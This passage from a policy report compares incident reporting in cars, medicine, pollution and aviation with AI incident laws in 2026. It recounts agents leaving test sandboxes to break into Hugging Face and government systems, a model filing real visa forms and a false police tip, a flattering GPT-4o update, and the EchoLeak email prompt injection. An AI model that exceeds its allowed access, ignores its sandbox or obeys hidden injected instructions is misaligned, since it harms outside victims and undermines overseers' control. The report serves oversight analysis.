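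Outsiders have little chance of finding such gaps. Lambert calculates that Tesla withholds the narrative in 99.9% of its reports, while GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota withhold essentially none of theirs. Lambert has to match the details Tesla does disclose, such as the city, the month and the speed, with local news stories one crash at a time.

### What Cruise left out

Tesla's late reports may have come from faulty data systems. Cruise had the data and left the worst part out.

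In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi hit a woman whom another car had knocked into its path. It stopped, then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate the company's conduct, found that Cruise staff knew about the dragging before they met regulators the next day. Cruise didn't mention the dragging in its first report to NHTSA or in the update it filed ten days later.

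In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a civil penalty of $1.5 million and to accept at least two years of closer reporting. That November it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine. California's utilities regulator had already fined it $112,500. The three penalties total about $2.1 million, which is little for a company on which General Motors had spent billions. Losing its California permits for driverless cars three weeks after the crash hurt it far more.

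Automatic reporting would have kept Cruise's interest in protecting itself out of the report, and it would have helped if the car had sent its recordings. If the car had sent only its conclusions, though, the report might have misled NHTSA. According to Cruise's recall notice, the software misclassified the impact as a side collision, after which the car was designed to pull over. A report based on that classification would have described a side collision followed by a normal stop. The video and motion data would have shown the dragging to anyone who reviewed them.

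### Medical devices and drugs

Medicine has had mandatory incident reports for decades, and researchers have studied them much more closely than crash reports. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives manufacturers 30 days to report after they learn that one of their devices may have been involved in a death or serious injury, or may have had certain malfunctions. BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* summarises a 2025 study of about 4.4 million such reports that the FDA received between September 2019 and December 2022.

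| When the FDA received the report | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Within 30 days of the manufacturer learning of the event | 3,146,957 | 71% |
| After 31 to 180 days | 197,606 | 4.5% |
| After more than 180 days | 402,891 | 9.1% |
| Unknown, because dates were missing or invalid | 685,094 | 15.5% |

BMJ Group puts the number of reports that missed the deadline at more than 1.2 million, but that figure includes every report without usable dates. About 600,000 reports, or 16% of those with usable dates, were demonstrably late, and 1,004 of these were reports of deaths. Three manufacturers accounted for more than half of the late reports, so a regulator could probably fix much of the problem by dealing with a few companies.

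These figures cover only events that manufacturers eventually reported, so they can't show how many went unreported. They also rely on the manufacturers' own accounts of when they learned of each event.

There is some indirect evidence of underreporting for medical devices that contain AI. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, searched for 903 such devices in the FDA's database and in safety notices from 18 European countries. They found no records for 826 of them, including 22 of the 43 devices that had been recalled. The search matched devices by name and may have missed some records, and a company can find a fault in its own tests before it harms a patient. Still, a lack of reports does not show that a device has no problems.

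The reports that do exist often lack basic information. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) found 943 reports linked to 823 AI devices. Most of the reports were about a laboratory machine that identifies microbes and a blood glucose app. None of the 943 gave the location of the event, and 32% gave no date, compared with about 22% of reports for medical devices in general. Two reports concerned deaths, and the text of both indicated no reason to blame the device.

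Babic and colleagues think the form is part of the problem because it comes from a system designed for hardware that can break, such as stents and hip implants. An AI device can fail without any part malfunctioning. It may work well on the patients in its training data but badly on patients at another hospital, or get worse as the patients change. A doctor who sees one wrong result can't tell that it is part of a pattern. AI agents are likely to have many failures of this kind.

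Doctors and nurses often don't report the problems they notice. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey* pools surveys in which about 45% of health professionals had come across an adverse event involving a device, but only about 17% had ever reported one. Results varied widely between surveys, so these averages are rough. Near misses seem to be reported even less often. *From model failure to system harm* cites an analysis of 266 reports on devices with machine learning, of which 16% described harm and 4% described near misses. Near misses are usually more common than accidents, so one near-miss report for every four reports of harm suggests that people mostly don't report them.

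The best-known estimate comes from drugs. Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions*, reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries. Each study had some independent way to estimate how many side effects had occurred, and compared that number with the reports that reached the authorities:

underreporting rate = 1 − (reports received ÷ reactions that occurred)

The median under-reporting rate was 94%, so only about one reaction in 17 was reported. In half the studies, the rate was between 82% and 98%. Serious reactions were somewhat more likely to be reported overall, but the median under-reporting rate was still 85% in 19 studies of particular serious reactions to particular drugs.

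These figures don't transfer directly to AI agents. Doctors in many countries report side effects voluntarily, and it is often unclear whether the drug or the illness caused a symptom. But doctors are trained observers with a patient in front of them. Office staff who find a strange order in the accounts have less reason to suspect software and probably don't know that an authority would want a report.

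### When China automated its air monitors

Most comparisons between human and automatic reporting are unfair because the two methods are applied to different events. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He, Jia and Liu, 2022) describes a case in which the method changed overnight while what it measured stayed the same.

Chinese cities had long measured their own air pollution, and local officials passed the figures up to the central government. Those officials' careers could suffer if they missed clean-air targets. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, because the central government (the principal) relied on local officials (its agents) for information that could make them look bad. From 2012 the central government introduced automatic monitoring stations, which sent their readings straight to it in real time. The public could also see the readings online.

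The study looks at reported levels of PM10, particles small enough to inhale, around the day each city automated its monitoring. Actual pollution changes with the weather and the season, but there is no reason for it to jump on the day a city changes how it reports. Using a regression discontinuity design, Greenstone and colleagues estimated, for each of 654 stations, the level that reported pollution was approaching just before the switch and the level at which it started just after. Because cities switched on different days, a single national event, such as a holiday or a cold spell, can't easily explain a jump in all of them.

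Reported PM10 rose by 35% immediately and stayed higher. Satellite measurements of haze showed no matching jump, so the air had apparently not changed. A station that used to report 100 micrograms per cubic metre would now report about 135. If the new figure is right, the old one had left out about a quarter of the pollution.

A jump like this could happen without anyone lying. New equipment might read higher than old equipment, or technicians might have unintentionally taken manual samples at cleaner times of day. Earlier work strengthens the case for manipulation. *'Effortless Perfection'* (Ghanem and Zhang, 2014) examined what cities reported between 2001 and 2010, when a day counted as a "blue sky day" if the pollution index was 100 or lower. In about half the cities, the figures had a suspicious break at exactly 100. Officials with a target to meet would have a reason to report 100 or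 less, whereas a badly calibrated instrument would read too low at every level and wouldn't create a break at 100.

The automatic figures seem to have helped ordinary people too. Greenstone and colleagues found that online searches for face masks and air filters increased after automation. People had apparently been buying too little protection because the official figures had been too low.

This is probably the best evidence that automatic reporting can correct a record that people had an interest in distorting. It worked because the readings no longer passed through the officials they might embarrass. But officials could still tamper with the instruments. In 2016, environmental officials in Xi'an stuffed cotton gauze into the air intakes of monitors, which then automatically reported the filtered air as cleaner. A court jailed several people for it the following year.

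### Power plants, electric cars and airliners

Some industries already send machine data continuously to an authority, or at least to someone other than the people whose work it records.

| | US power plants | Electric cars in China | Airliners |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the equipment records | Gases in the chimney, including sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides, and the rate at which they flow | Location, speed, charge, battery voltages and temperatures, fault alarms | Hundreds of readings or more, such as speed, altitude and the positions of the controls |
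| Who receives the data | The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | The manufacturer, which forwards it to government platforms | The airline, which may share anonymised data |
| When they receive it | Every quarter, as hourly figures | At least every 30 seconds, with second-by-second data around a serious alarm | After the flight |

#### Power plants

The US monitors date from the Acid Rain Program, which Congress created in 1990. It capped the total amount of sulphur dioxide from power plants and let companies trade allowances to emit it. Trading only works if a ton at one plant is really the same as a ton at another, so plants had to install continuous monitors. For each hour, software calculates the mass of the gas from two measurements:

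mass emitted = constant × concentration of the gas × volume of exhaust

The constant only converts the units. Plants test the monitors daily, usually with gas of a known concentration, and a company official certifies the figures before sending them to the EPA. People are still involved, but they have little discretion over the hourly figures.

When a reliable monitor stops working for a short time, the plant fills the gap with the average of the hours before and after. For longer gaps or less reliable monitors, it has to use increasingly pessimistic values. Once a monitor has worked for less than 80% of the time, the plant has to assume the highest concentration it could emit. It needs an allowance for every ton, so missing data costs it money. The crash reporting order created the opposite incentive, because a broken feed made Tesla's record look better for a while.

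Sulphur dioxide emissions from these plants have fallen by more than 90% since 1990. The cap, cheaper low-sulphur coal and the shift to natural gas caused much of the drop, and nobody knows how far emissions would have fallen with weaker monitors. The monitors' clearest benefit is that they made the cap enforceable.

China has also put continuous monitors on its power plants, with more mixed results. *Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China* (Karplus, Zhang and Almond, 2018) compared the monitors' readings with satellite data after stricter limits took effect in July 2014. The monitors recorded a fall of about 14% in sulphur dioxide concentrations. Satellite data broadly confirmed the fall where the new limits were moderate but showed no matching fall in the regions with the toughest limits, which suggests that some plants there misreported their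 emissions. Unlike the city air stations, which had bypassed local officials, these monitors stood on the property of the companies they measured.

#### Electric cars in China

China's electric cars come closer to a continuous feed. The 2016 version of the national standard GB/T 32960 describes a unit in the car that sends data to the manufacturer at least every 30 seconds while the car is in use. If the car detects a fault of the most serious grade, such as a dangerously hot battery, it sends a record for every second from 30 seconds before the alarm to 30 seconds after. The manufacturer's platform passes the data on to government platforms.

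The Associated Press reported in 2018 that more than 200 manufacturers, including Tesla, Volkswagen and Ford, were sending such data to government-backed centres. Officials said the reasons for collecting it included safety, planning and preventing fraud in electric car subsidies.

There is much less evidence on whether it prevents fires. *Fault prognosis of battery system based on accurate voltage abnormity prognosis using long short-term memory neural networks* (Hong, Wang and Yao, 2019) used data from a monitoring centre in Beijing to predict abnormal battery voltages. This shows that the feed can contain an early warning. Working out whether it saves lives would also require data on how often the warnings were right, how many drivers heeded them and how many fires would have happened otherwise. There seems to be no public study of the Chinese platform's effect on fires comparable to the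 work of Greenstone and colleagues on air pollution.

Batteries are also relatively easy to monitor. Overheating is dangerous in every car, and engineers know roughly which temperatures and voltages indicate a problem. It would be much harder for the platform to detect that a car had misjudged a pedestrian's intentions, since its battery could be working perfectly at the time.

#### Airliners

Airlines use flight data monitoring to look for problems in ordinary flights as well as in crashes. Software searches the data for breaches of set limits, such as overly fast approaches or hard landings. International standards require such a programme for large airliners, but it is voluntary in the United States. The airline keeps the detailed data, and pilots have some protection from punishment.

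An accident in 2014 shows what such data can reveal. A Gulfstream business jet crashed on take-off at Bedford, Massachusetts, killing all seven people on board, because the crew had left on a lock that holds the controls still when the plane is parked. A routine check of the controls would have exposed the mistake. The NTSB later found, from recorder data that had gone unexamined for months, that the same crew had completed the full check before only two of their previous 175 take-offs.

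The NTSB then asked the National Business Aviation Association to find out whether other crews did the same. The association examined data from 143,756 business aircraft flights between 2013 and 2015. Crews made only a partial check before 15.6% of the flights and no check before another 2%. Few pilots would have reported this, since most of these flights ended without trouble. The data also included the number of flights, an exposure figure that NHTSA's crash reports lack.

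It is harder to show how many accidents airlines avoid this way, because flying also became much safer over the same decades for other reasons, including better warning systems and training. Good experimental evidence shows that monitoring changes how pilots fly, but it concerns fuel use. In *The Impact of Management Practices on Employee Productivity*, Gosnell, List and Metcalfe (2020) ran an eight-month experiment with airline captains and found that monitoring them and setting targets led them to save more fuel. Monitoring could plausibly have a similar effect on safety, although pilots who already want to save fuel need less persuading than pilots who think a checklist is pointless.

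Airlines also collect reports from pilots, because they don't treat the recorded data as sufficient by itself. A recorder can show that a plane came in too fast, but not that the controller had asked the crew to hurry or that the captain was tired.

### Why an agent's mistakes are harder to measure

Automatic reporting can stop people from withholding information, as it did with Chinese city officials, but it misses whatever the sensor doesn't measure. Tesla's telemetry missed many crashes because no airbag opened.

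The second problem is likely to be much bigger for an AI agent than for a chimney. A technician can check a sulphur dioxide monitor by feeding it a known amount of the gas, and a given concentration means the same thing at every plant. But an agent's order for thirty office chairs may be a mistake at one company and a good purchase at another.

A car can also deploy an airbag at the right time without information about where the driver meant to go. But when an agent deletes a folder, the number of deleted files isn't enough to determine whether it tidied up or destroyed a month's work, and the owner may only find out weeks later.

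Pollution researchers could also check the monitors' readings against satellite data, but there is no equally independent source of data on what agents do inside thousands of companies. Reports from customers and suppliers could supply some of the missing information, but they would probably be as patchy as doctors' reports of side effects.

Some of an agent's activity is nearly as easy to measure as sulphur dioxide emissions. Its software can record how many purchases it made, how much it spent, how many files it deleted and how many hours it ran. An authority could use these counts as its exposure figures, and an unusual rise in deletions might be worth investigating.

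## What must AI companies report today, and what did the rules catch in 2026?

No AI law yet requires any part of an incident report to be automatic. Under the existing laws, as under the crash reporting order, a company's staff report an incident after the company learns of it. The laws apply mainly to the developers of the most capable models, and their thresholds for reporting are high. During 2026, AI agents broke into company and government systems, submitted visa applications and sent the police a false tip about a murder. None of these incidents clearly met the threshold in any of the laws.

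### The laws and their thresholds

| Rule | Who must report | What they must report | Deadline | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers of frontier (most capable) models | Critical safety incidents | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, from the start of 2027 | Developers of frontier models | Essentially the same as in California | 72 hours | In New York, up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
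| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models | Serious incidents | Without undue delay | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU AI Act, Article 73, postponed to December 2027 for most systems | Providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants | Serious incidents | 15 days, or less for deaths and for disruption of critical infrastructure | Set by each member state |
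| White House demand of 9 October 2026 | All AI companies | "Incidents involving their models" | Immediately | None stated |

SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its definition of a critical safety incident matters most, because New York and Illinois have adopted it too. It has four categories:

1. Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), and this results in death or injury.
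2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to produce such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The first three categories apply only after harm has occurred, and the fourth requires several conditions to be met at once.

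Developers report incidents through a web portal, much as carmakers do under the crash reporting order. Members of the public can use the portal too, according to *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, a web page from Cal OES, the state emergency office that receives the reports. The largest developers must also send the office summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, normally every three months.

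Unlike NHTSA's crash reports, California's reports are confidential. The office doesn't have to publish anonymised annual summaries until 2027, so the number of reports companies filed in 2026 is not yet public. SB 53 requires companies to tell the authorities but doesn't require them to tell the victims, so a developer whose agent broke into a hospital's computers could comply without contacting the hospital.

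The EU's definition of a serious incident covers much the same harms as the OECD's, including serious harm to property. Article 55 sets no deadline in days, but a voluntary code of practice that the European Commission published in 2025 sets deadlines of two to 15 days, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the code.

Article 73 will eventually affect many more companies, because it covers AI used for purposes such as recruitment and credit scoring. It would have started to affect them in August 2026, but the EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

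US law also has some general disclosure rules, described in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026). A public company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that the incident is material to investors. All 50 states require companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain kinds of personal information. These rules were little help in 2026, because most of the known break-ins by AI agents exposed no personal data and Anthropic did not file to become a public company until October. Merken and Scarcella conclude that a company that discovers alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear duty to tell the public.

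### The federal demand and its definitions

On 9 October 2026, the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force that President Trump had announced five days earlier, told AI companies to disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) published the full statement in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*. The task force called the process "not optional", but it cited no statute, named no penalty and did not define an incident. It did refer to a memorandum of understanding with the leading developers, so companies may have felt obliged to comply. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, describes the demand as a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over AI companies.

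Some details came later, but others are still missing. According to Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026), the task force asked Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon, to design a process for developers to report incidents to federal officials. The next day, the standards agency NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA published voluntary guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). It sets out ten practices, including notifying the government, coordinating with affected parties and sharing information publicly.

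The guidance is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, although the agencies say that parts may also apply to deployers. It defines two kinds of event:

- In a **control incident**, one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures that the operator has set to define the task or ensure human oversight. These policies can be implicit, and the actions need not affect anyone outside the company.
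- A **control near miss** is an event that did not become a control incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent's action. If an agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in a web page, an attack known as prompt injection, the agencies treat its actions as instructed. The attack may still be a cybersecurity incident, but it isn't primarily a control incident.

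Unlike the state and EU definitions, the federal definition doesn't depend on harm. If the supplier's clerk cancels the order for thirty chairs in time, the OECD counts the event as only a near miss. The event could still be a control incident under the federal definition, because the agent left the test site.

This seems a better basis for reporting by agents, because a developer can find evidence in an agent's own log that it left its test site, while the harm may happen in somebody else's accounts. But companies would have to decide which actions are "significant" and what an implicit policy allows. The agencies tell organisations to set their own severity criteria, and they list severity scores among the areas that need more work.

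In November, federal agencies were still working out how to share information, collect evidence and divide responsibilities between developers, deployers and users, all of which NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists as future work. Fischer and Presta wrote in *AI Goes Off Script* (2026) on 30 November that no US federal law clearly required companies to report agents breaking out of their tests.

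### The Hugging Face break-in and the state laws

The best-known incident of 2026 began in July, when OpenAI was testing how well agents built on two of its models could carry out cyberattacks. The company had switched off some of its usual safeguards and confined the agents to an environment that should have had no internet access. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to do better on the test.

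Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it on 16 July. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that its agents were responsible. It later published a technical report and let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, carry out its own investigation.

Arnold and Llerena (2026) conclude in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that the three state laws arguably don't cover this event, though it seems like the kind of event a law on frontier AI should cover. Nobody was killed or injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so the first three categories don't apply. The third is the most striking because it covers losing control of an agent only if someone gets hurt.

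That leaves deception, which has three parts:

| What the law requires | Did the break-in meet it? |
|---|---|
| The model used deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert its controls or monitoring | Possibly. The agents got around OpenAI's restrictions, but they may simply have used every means available, without trying to hide it |
| It did so outside an evaluation designed to produce that behaviour | Arguably. The test called for attacks inside a closed environment, not on a real company |
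| The way it did so showed a materially increased catastrophic risk | Doubtful. The harm was small and a long way from mass injury |

The break-in would have to meet all three. Arnold and Llerena point out that deciding whether an agent was deceptive, or whether the risk of catastrophe has increased, takes a good deal of information, which a report is meant to provide. A developer that isn't sure whether it has to report can therefore keep the evidence that would settle the question to itself. Even a legally required report may contain little more than the date and a brief summary.

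A high threshold saves a small office from reading about every strange thing an agent does, but that is a weak reason to leave out the Hugging Face case. Including it would have added only one report, and many researchers considered the case among the most informative events of the year.

New York and Illinois will require companies to report within 72 hours instead of 15 days, but the events they must report are essentially the same, so a similar break-in in 2027 could again fall outside all three laws.

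### Why lawyers disagree about the EU's definition

OpenAI told the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, about the Hugging Face break-in. It is unclear whether OpenAI was required to.

Fischer and Presta give the argument that the break-in did not count as a serious incident. It didn't kill or injure anyone, disrupt critical infrastructure or infringe fundamental rights, and it arguably did no serious harm to property. The Commission's guidance includes cybersecurity breaches among serious incidents, but it isn't binding, and a court could decide that the Commission had added a category that isn't in the Act.

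Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, argue that the break-in was reportable but warn that future incidents may not be. Much depends on what "property" means. If it includes a company's computer systems, an intruder who forces the company to investigate and rebuild them has harmed property, and the remaining question is whether the harm was serious. If it means only physical things or large financial losses, almost any break-in that leaks no important data will fall outside the definition.

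It is also unclear whether the Act covers the incident, because it largely exempts research and testing on unreleased models, and at least one of OpenAI's two models was unreleased. The Commission says the largest developers' duties cover a model's whole life, including its development. That makes sense because developers often run their most capable models internally before release, but this too is the Commission's interpretation rather than a settled rule.

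The AI Office has opened an investigation into the incident. According to Fischer and Presta, OpenAI had told the office about the incident, but the office had judged the disclosure insufficient. In July, Arnold and Llerena listed questions that the public could not yet answer, such as how OpenAI detected the breach, how long this took, how hard it was to stop the agents and how their safeguards differed from those of public models. A useful report would presumably answer most of these.

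The investigation is also an early test of the Commission's powers. Article 55 has applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it until 2 August 2026, a few weeks after the break-in. If the Commission decides that OpenAI's report was inadequate, the company might dispute both what the duty required and whether it existed at all. That argument is harder for companies that signed the code of practice, because the code explicitly covers serious cybersecurity breaches.

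### Incidents that came to light later

The Hugging Face case led developers to look back through their own records, where they found more.

**The Medicare statistics portal.** On 18 June, an OpenAI agent gained access to a public website with statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent reached four Australian government systems, including this one, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which draws on reports by the Guardian and TechCrunch. OpenAI found the activity in mid-August while reviewing earlier tests. It notified Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September, 84 days after the event. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the case public on 24 September and said the agent was not believed to have accessed personal information, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare,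 Albanese reveals* (2026).

An Anthropic model was meant to practise filling in a copy of a US visa application form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted 20 incomplete applications, one in May and 19 in August. Anthropic discovered this in late September and told the department on 8 October. The department had not processed any of the applications.

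On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, submitted a false tip through a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The model was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, and it filled in the site's form to say that it might have information about a case. Associated Press' *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October. It was still in the website's records, marked as spam, and had never reached the police.

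Anthropic published both cases on 9 October. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) does not name the organisations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. But the State Department and the Philadelphia police confirmed that they were involved.

**Break-ins during Anthropic's security tests.** Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained access to outside companies' systems. The models' instructions said that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic announced three of the cases on 30 July. It did not find the fourth, which happened in January, until August.

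Google's Gemini broke into three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it. Fischer and Presta say Google waited nearly two months to tell the public, and did so only when the *Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

California did not clearly require companies to report any of these incidents. They caused no injuries, and nothing suggests that the models were deceiving their developers in a way that made a catastrophe more likely. The police tip might have deceived a detective, but the law is about deceiving the developer. Haiku may also be too small to count as a frontier model. The break-ins might be reportable in the EU if its definition of an incident includes cybersecurity breaches, but the visa forms and the police tip would be much harder to fit into that definition.

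The federal definition of a control incident fits these incidents better. Hoefer thinks the visa forms look much like a control incident, since the model left its practice environment without being told to. The police tip is less clear, because Anthropic had told the model to carry out tasks on random web pages, and filling in forms is a common one. Whether the tip was "uninstructed" depends on an implicit policy against sending false information to real people. Most people would consider that policy obvious, but the model apparently did not follow it.

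### Which delays could automatic reporting have prevented?

The time between an incident and a report has two parts:

total delay = time to find the incident + time to tell someone

A machine that sends its findings immediately can shorten only the second part. In the cases developers found in their own records, the first part was usually longer.

| Incident | Happened | Developer found it | Authority or victim told | Public | Time to find | Time to tell |
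|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's fourth break-in | January | August | By 9 September | 9 September | About seven months | Less than six weeks |
| First visa form | May | Late September | 8 October | 9 October | Four to five months | One to two weeks |
| Medicare portal | 18 June | Mid-August | 10 September | 24 September | About eight weeks | Nearly four weeks |
| Police tip | 18 July | Late September | 7 October | 9 October | About ten weeks | One to two weeks |
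| Other 19 visa forms | August | Late September | 8 October | 9 October | Three to eight weeks | One to two weeks |

The Philadelphia police criticised a delay of about two months in detecting and reporting the tip, according to Hoefer. Nearly all of the delay was in detection, so even if software had messaged the police the moment Anthropic discovered the tip, the message would still have arrived in late September.

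The Medicare case involved a more serious failure to notify the government. OpenAI knew about the access for nearly four weeks before it contacted the Australian government. It said that it had wanted to finish investigating and provide a detailed account, and that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. With automatic reporting, OpenAI could not have chosen to wait. If an ordinary deadline had applied, a 15-day limit would have cut the delay nearly in half, and a 72-hour limit would have removed almost all of it. Anthropic notified the State Department and the police within roughly the 15 days that California allows, but it would have missed a 72-hour deadline.

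Google also failed to tell the public for two months. An automatic report to an authority wouldn't necessarily have informed the public, since the authority might have kept it confidential, as California does.

The Hugging Face incident doesn't fit the table because the victim noticed it first. Hugging Face runs a large computing platform and has security staff who look for intruders. The police website had only a spam filter, which caught the message but could not show that an AI model had sent it.

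Anthropic had kept the transcripts of its tests, so recording, the first of the three jobs, had worked, but detection failed. Its first search for break-ins covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed a set in which the model also had internet access. Anthropic came across that set, which contained the fourth break-in, while gathering material for METR. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. This search found the same four break-ins and nothing else as serious.

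Anthropic discovered the visa forms and the police tip later in September, after publishing those results. It considers these incidents much less severe, so they don't contradict the results. But they suggest that a company looking for hacking can easily overlook a model that fills in the wrong form.

Some of the activity that seems to have gone undetected may have been noticed but not reported. In a follow-up letter, the office of Rep. Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, asks whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular, the company that built the tests, noticed unusual activity before 23 July, and whether anyone kept and reviewed the network logs. According to the letter, Anthropic had not addressed the question about unusual activity when Casar first asked it. If an engineer saw strange traffic in the spring and thought little of it, an automatic alert to an authority might have made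 a difference after all.

These cases also come from a setting where incidents are unusually easy to find. All of them happened in developers' tests or internal work, where the company owns the records and can search millions of them. When a deployed agent orders chairs or deletes files at a customer's office, the developer may not have the log at all, and the customer probably has no team reading it. What appears on the public list for 2026 therefore probably depends more on where people looked than on where agents went wrong.

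A quick report also achieves little if nobody is ready for it. OpenAI's email about Medicare went to a public inbox that staff checked once a day. Services Australia read it on 11 September, told the national cyber intelligence agency four days later, and first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September, twelve days after the email arrived.

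## What would an AI agent have to record?

OpenAI and Anthropic were able to find incidents involving their agents months after they happened because they had kept records of what the agents did. A law on automatic reporting would have to specify what such records contain. The obvious model is the crash recorder found in nearly every new car sold in the United States. Its data on a crash would fit in a long paragraph of text.

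### What cars record

A car's event data recorder is usually in the module that controls the airbags. It holds the last few seconds of data in temporary memory. If the car crashes hard enough, it copies the data to permanent memory, using stored electricity in case the crash has cut off the battery. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026) lists 15 items that every recorder must capture, including the car's speed, the accelerator, the brake, the driver's seat belt, the time the front airbags took to open, and whether the recorder finished saving the file.

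A car's event data recorder takes 11 speed readings, an initial one and then two per second for five seconds. According to NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2024), a typical crash record takes up about 929 bytes, even with many optional items. US law doesn't require cars to have a recorder, but a manufacturer that installs one must use the standard format and make a tool for reading the data commercially available.

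Five seconds of recording before a crash is often too short. A study for NHTSA found that recorders missed the start of the driver's steering in 80% of rear-end crashes and 88% of crashes in which the car left the road. NHTSA is therefore extending the period to 20 seconds, with ten readings per second. Manufacturers will phase in the change between September 2028 and September 2031.

The US recorder doesn't have to show whether a person or a machine was driving. UN Regulation 157 requires a second recorder to show this in cars with automated lane keeping, which can steer and control speed on motorways. Under the text from UNECE, the UN commission through which many countries agree on vehicle rules, this recorder adds an entry when the system switches on or off, asks the driver to take over, starts an emergency manoeuvre or detects a collision. Each entry gives the event, the reason, the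 date and the time to within a second. An investigator must also be able to tell which software version the car was running. About 2,500 entries cover six months of use.

The regulation also has a rule that would suit agents. The driving system can't switch on unless its recorder is working, and if the recorder fails during a journey, the system must ask the driver to take over.

Car data can be small and standard because engineers chose a short list of numbers and events in advance, and every car has a speed and a brake. A crash is also an obvious moment for the recorder to save data. None of this is true of AI agents in general. One agent may browse shops while another edits code, and much of the important information is text.

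Even car recorders need more data once machines do all the driving. In June, UNECE (2026) adopted Regulation 185 for automated driving systems. According to UN News (2026), it requires every vehicle it covers to store safety-relevant data for oversight. UNECE's *DSSAD guidance document* recommends recording sensor information around a collision as well as a list of events. A related UNECE proposal would require images from seven seconds before the trigger to seven seconds after it. Images can help an investigator tell whether the system missed a pedestrian or detected one and chose the wrong response.

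### What caused the agent's mistake?

What an agent needs to record depends on what investigators will want to find out. Ezell and colleagues start from the possible causes of an incident and work back to the information that would reveal each one. They borrow this approach from fields such as aviation, where investigators look for a chain of causes rather than a single error.

| Type of cause | What it might be in the case of the thirty chairs | Information that would help |
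|---|---|---|
| System: how the developer built the agent | The agent's software has no check that blocks real purchases during practice | System prompt (the developer's standing instructions), logs from the agent's software, documentation, records of changes |
| Contextual: the task and surroundings | The instructions were vague, or the saved login worked on both sites | The user's instructions, the web pages the agent received, information about its tools |
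| Cognitive: an error in carrying out the task | The agent overlooked the site's address | Reasoning text, outputs and actions |

Reasoning text and actions can also help with the other two types. Ezell and colleagues divide cognitive errors into failures of observation, understanding, decision-making and action. The agent might have overlooked the address, mistaken the live site for the copy, recognised the live site and chosen it anyway, or planned to stop at the basket but clicked one button too many. These labels describe faults in behaviour and don't imply that the agent has a human-like mind.

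System causes are the hardest to find from one customer's log. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o excessively flattering. The company suspected that the problem came from a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial. An investigator could read thousands of flattering conversations without discovering this, but a record of the changes would at least show where to look.

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions, without the user clicking on anything. Even after researchers reported the flaw and Microsoft fixed it, the public information didn't fully explain what had gone wrong. Ezell and colleagues could tell that Copilot's software had failed to filter out the malicious email or stop the data from leaving. They could not tell whether the model had mistaken the hidden text for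 a user's request or had recognised it as malicious and obeyed anyway. The first problem might call for clearer labels on text from outside, and the second for different training. To determine which had occurred, investigators would need the log, the reasoning text and the records of Microsoft's changes.

### What to send and what to keep

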